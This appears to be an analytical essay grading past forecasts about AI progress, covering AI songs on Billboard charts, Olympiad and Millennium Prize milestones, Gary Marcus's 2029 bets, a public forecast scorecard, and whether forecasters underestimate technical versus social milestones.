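In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by the AI act Breaking Rust became the first AI-generated song to top a Billboard chart, according to heise online's *Walk My Walk*. The chart ranks country songs by paid downloads. The song stayed at number one for three weeks, ahead of "Choosin' Texas" by the human singer Ella Langley, according to The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart*.

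That doesn't meet the criterion. The "Top 40" usually means the first 40 places on the Hot 100, Billboard's main chart, which combines streaming, radio play and sales across all genres. Few people still buy downloads, so a small group of fans can push a song to the top of a sales chart. "Choosin' Texas" had sold fewer downloads than an AI-generated song, but by July 2026 it was number one on the Hot 100, according to Michigan Public's *These three artists are poised to invade the top of the pop charts* (2026).

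Other AI acts have done well on smaller charts. Xania Monet reached number three on Hot Gospel Songs, and Enlly Blue reached number 15 for rock downloads (Mixmag Asia's *AI generated track hits number 1 US Billboard singles chart*). Monet also topped the R&B download chart (Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*). But Monet was created by Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet and songwriter who uses the music generator Suno, so the songs are AI-assisted if Jones writes the words.

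Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) states that AI songs are on "the Billboard top 100 charts" but doesn't give a song title or chart position. It may be referring to the genre charts.

Billboard may also be keeping AI songs off the Hot 100. The chart blog DJRobBlog describes a song that earned enough points for the Hot 100 but didn't appear there. Its producer said that the female voice was his own, heavily altered, while others suspected AI. The blogger found no formal rule against AI songs. If Billboard does exclude them, a song could be good enough for the Top 40 and never enter it, just as AI work could be good enough for a Nobel or a Pulitzer and not win one. The survey asked only for a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, so a Top 40 hit would prove that AI had met the criterion, but AI could also meet it without one.

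### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. They include questions on four AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

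| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The result favours the experts by almost 4 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence about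 the forecasters' accuracy than four independent misses would be.

In the same tournament, the forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

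### A Millennium Prize Problem, 14 years early

The institute's later expert panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The quoted wording is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median estimate was 20% for 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and 60% for 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues.

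AI met that criterion in 2026. The Riemann proof counts whether Claude solved the problem or only assisted, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settles the official version of a second problem. The 60% forecast therefore scores 0.16 and the 20% forecast 0.64. The median for 2027 can't have been higher than the one for 2030, so it scores at least 0.64 too. The quarter of the panel who put the 2040 chance above 81% score under 0.04, and the quarter below 30% score over 0.49.

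The panel was more surprised than the 60% suggests. If its 20% probability for 2030 was spread evenly from the summer of 2025, only about 5% fell before the end of November 2026.

A criterion based on the prize money would give a different result. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, dated 4 December 2026, called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute said its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and it expects understanding the proof to be arduous. The rules also require a two-year wait after publication. Someone who had bet that the prize would be awarded by 2027 would therefore lose, even though the proof was announced in time.

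Metaculus users expected a longer wait. Their median date for the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved, by people or AI, was September 2031, as listed beside the question *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) had a median of December 2035 for an AI to solve one independently, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. It had only 17 forecasters, and the results of 2026 don't clearly meet its terms because people guided the work.

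Even people watching closely didn't expect the proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast for the hypothesis was in the 2040s in July 2026 and still about 2035 just before the announcement, though many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. When a forecaster asked Claude about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05%, which resulted in a log score of −7.6. Claude later recognized that it should have treated the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about an event that may already have happened.

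Forecasters can also overcorrect. One real-money contract was on whether P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028. Its price rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week of the announcement. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### Marcus's list for 2029

In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet based on five things he said AI would not be able to do in 2029. Four of them reappeared in his later bet with Brundage: understanding films, answering questions about novels, writing bug-free code and converting proofs. The fifth was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. None of the five has a final verdict. AI is probably closest to answering questions about novels, and it has come much closer to converting proofs since it wrote the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs in Lean. Cooking requires a robot,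 so progress in mathematics is little evidence of progress on that task.

Marcus can be proved wrong on any of these predictions before 2029, because a system that passes a fair test in 2027 will almost certainly still pass in 2029, but he can't be proved right until then. A scorekeeper who counts only settled predictions could therefore record only failures for him until 2029, even if four of the five eventually hold.

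### How the AI Forecast Ledger grades claims

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard for what the site calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. For each claim, it publishes a written criterion, dated links to the evidence with archived copies, and a history of changes to the verdict. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdict blind. As of 4 September 2026, the scorecard had settled five of 11 claims, with one hit and four misses.

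AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, had said only that the probability was at least 16%, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had given 8%. Christiano recorded both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. On that basis, their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have beaten both with 0.25. A play-money market on the same event had stood at 58% before one trader pushed it down to 40%.

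Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving the event twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano agreed to this in advance, promising him one "bit" of credit, or one doubling. The event did happen, but calling Yudkowsky's forecast a "hit" is misleading because he thought the event would probably not happen.

One miss was a famous optimistic claim by Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger's criterion was whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not, and the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

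That is a fair test of Hinton's career advice, but not of his claim about ability. A program could read scans better than people while hospitals hired more radiologists, perhaps because doctors were ordering more scans. Testing the claim about ability would require comparing the program's diagnoses with those of radiologists. The September scorecard is also less useful as evidence than the August one. Its headline figure is a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055, which can't show what had happened by 2021.

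The AI Forecast Ledger's list of claims also changes. An open claim about AI agents earning revenue was there in mid-August but gone by September, and two others had moved from "pending" to "on track". If a site can drop claims before they are resolved, its hit rate depends partly on which ones it keeps.

### Technical milestones and social ones

These results suggest that people tend to expect technical milestones later than they happen and adoption or recognition earlier, but the evidence is mixed.

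| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam, 2016 survey | Technical | 26 years too late |
| Olympiad gold, 2022 tournament | Technical | Too late |
| Millennium problem, 2025 panel | Technical | Too late |
| Folding laundry by 2021, 2016 survey | Technical | Too early |
| AI smarter than any human by end of 2025, Musk | Technical | Too early |
| Journalism Pulitzer for a program by 2016, Hammond | Recognition | Too early |
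| Nobel for AI-aided research by 2034, Pendlebury | Recognition | Right, but the prize came sooner than he expected |
| Radiologists displaced by 2021, Hinton | Adoption | Too early |

Nearly all the technical milestones that arrived earlier than forecast involve mathematics or exams, where work can be checked by computer or against an answer key. Folding laundry is also technical, but the 2016 researchers were too optimistic about it. Forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic about checkable tasks more than about technology in general.

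The forecasts that were too late come from large groups answering a questionnaire, while most of those that were too early come from famous individuals, some of whom were promoting a company. The difference could therefore be due to who made the forecasts or to what they were forecasting. To separate the two explanations, the same people have to forecast both kinds of milestone.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, taken around the start of 2025, about the year ahead. Half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted that AI would score 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for computer use and cybersecurity and too high for a programming test. They expected annualized revenue at three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion,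 but it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Over this single year, the forecasters showed no general tendency to underestimate technical progress.

### Famous misses and unfinished forecasts

Bold predictions are memorable when they fail, so a list of them probably contains too many failures. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) avoids that problem by grading every forecast its publisher has made since 2018. Of 69 forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate of 48% is far above the Ledger's 20%, but the publisher grades its own forecasts and chooses questions that will be resolved within about a year. The Ledger also has only five settled claims. If each had a 48% chance of coming true, there would still be about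 a 21% chance of one hit or none.

Forecasts that underestimated AI get less attention. The Ledger has no entry for the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold, although their forecast was as bad as most of those it lists.

Forecasts that haven't come due distort the record further. Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023, when no milestone could have been late yet because the earliest median date was 2024. He found that nine milestones had arrived before their median dates and none after. Better evidence that the experts' dates were too late is that eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the experts had given them even a 10% chance. With 32 milestones, a well-calibrated group should see only about three arrive that early. Three of the nine had already happened when the experts answered, which suggests that part of the problem was that some experts weren't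 following the news.

The same caution applies to creative work. Forecasts for mathematics have already proved too late, but the researchers' 2022 median forecast for an AI bestseller is 2032. Until then, the lack of one can't show that they were too optimistic, though a confirmed bestseller could show that they were too pessimistic.
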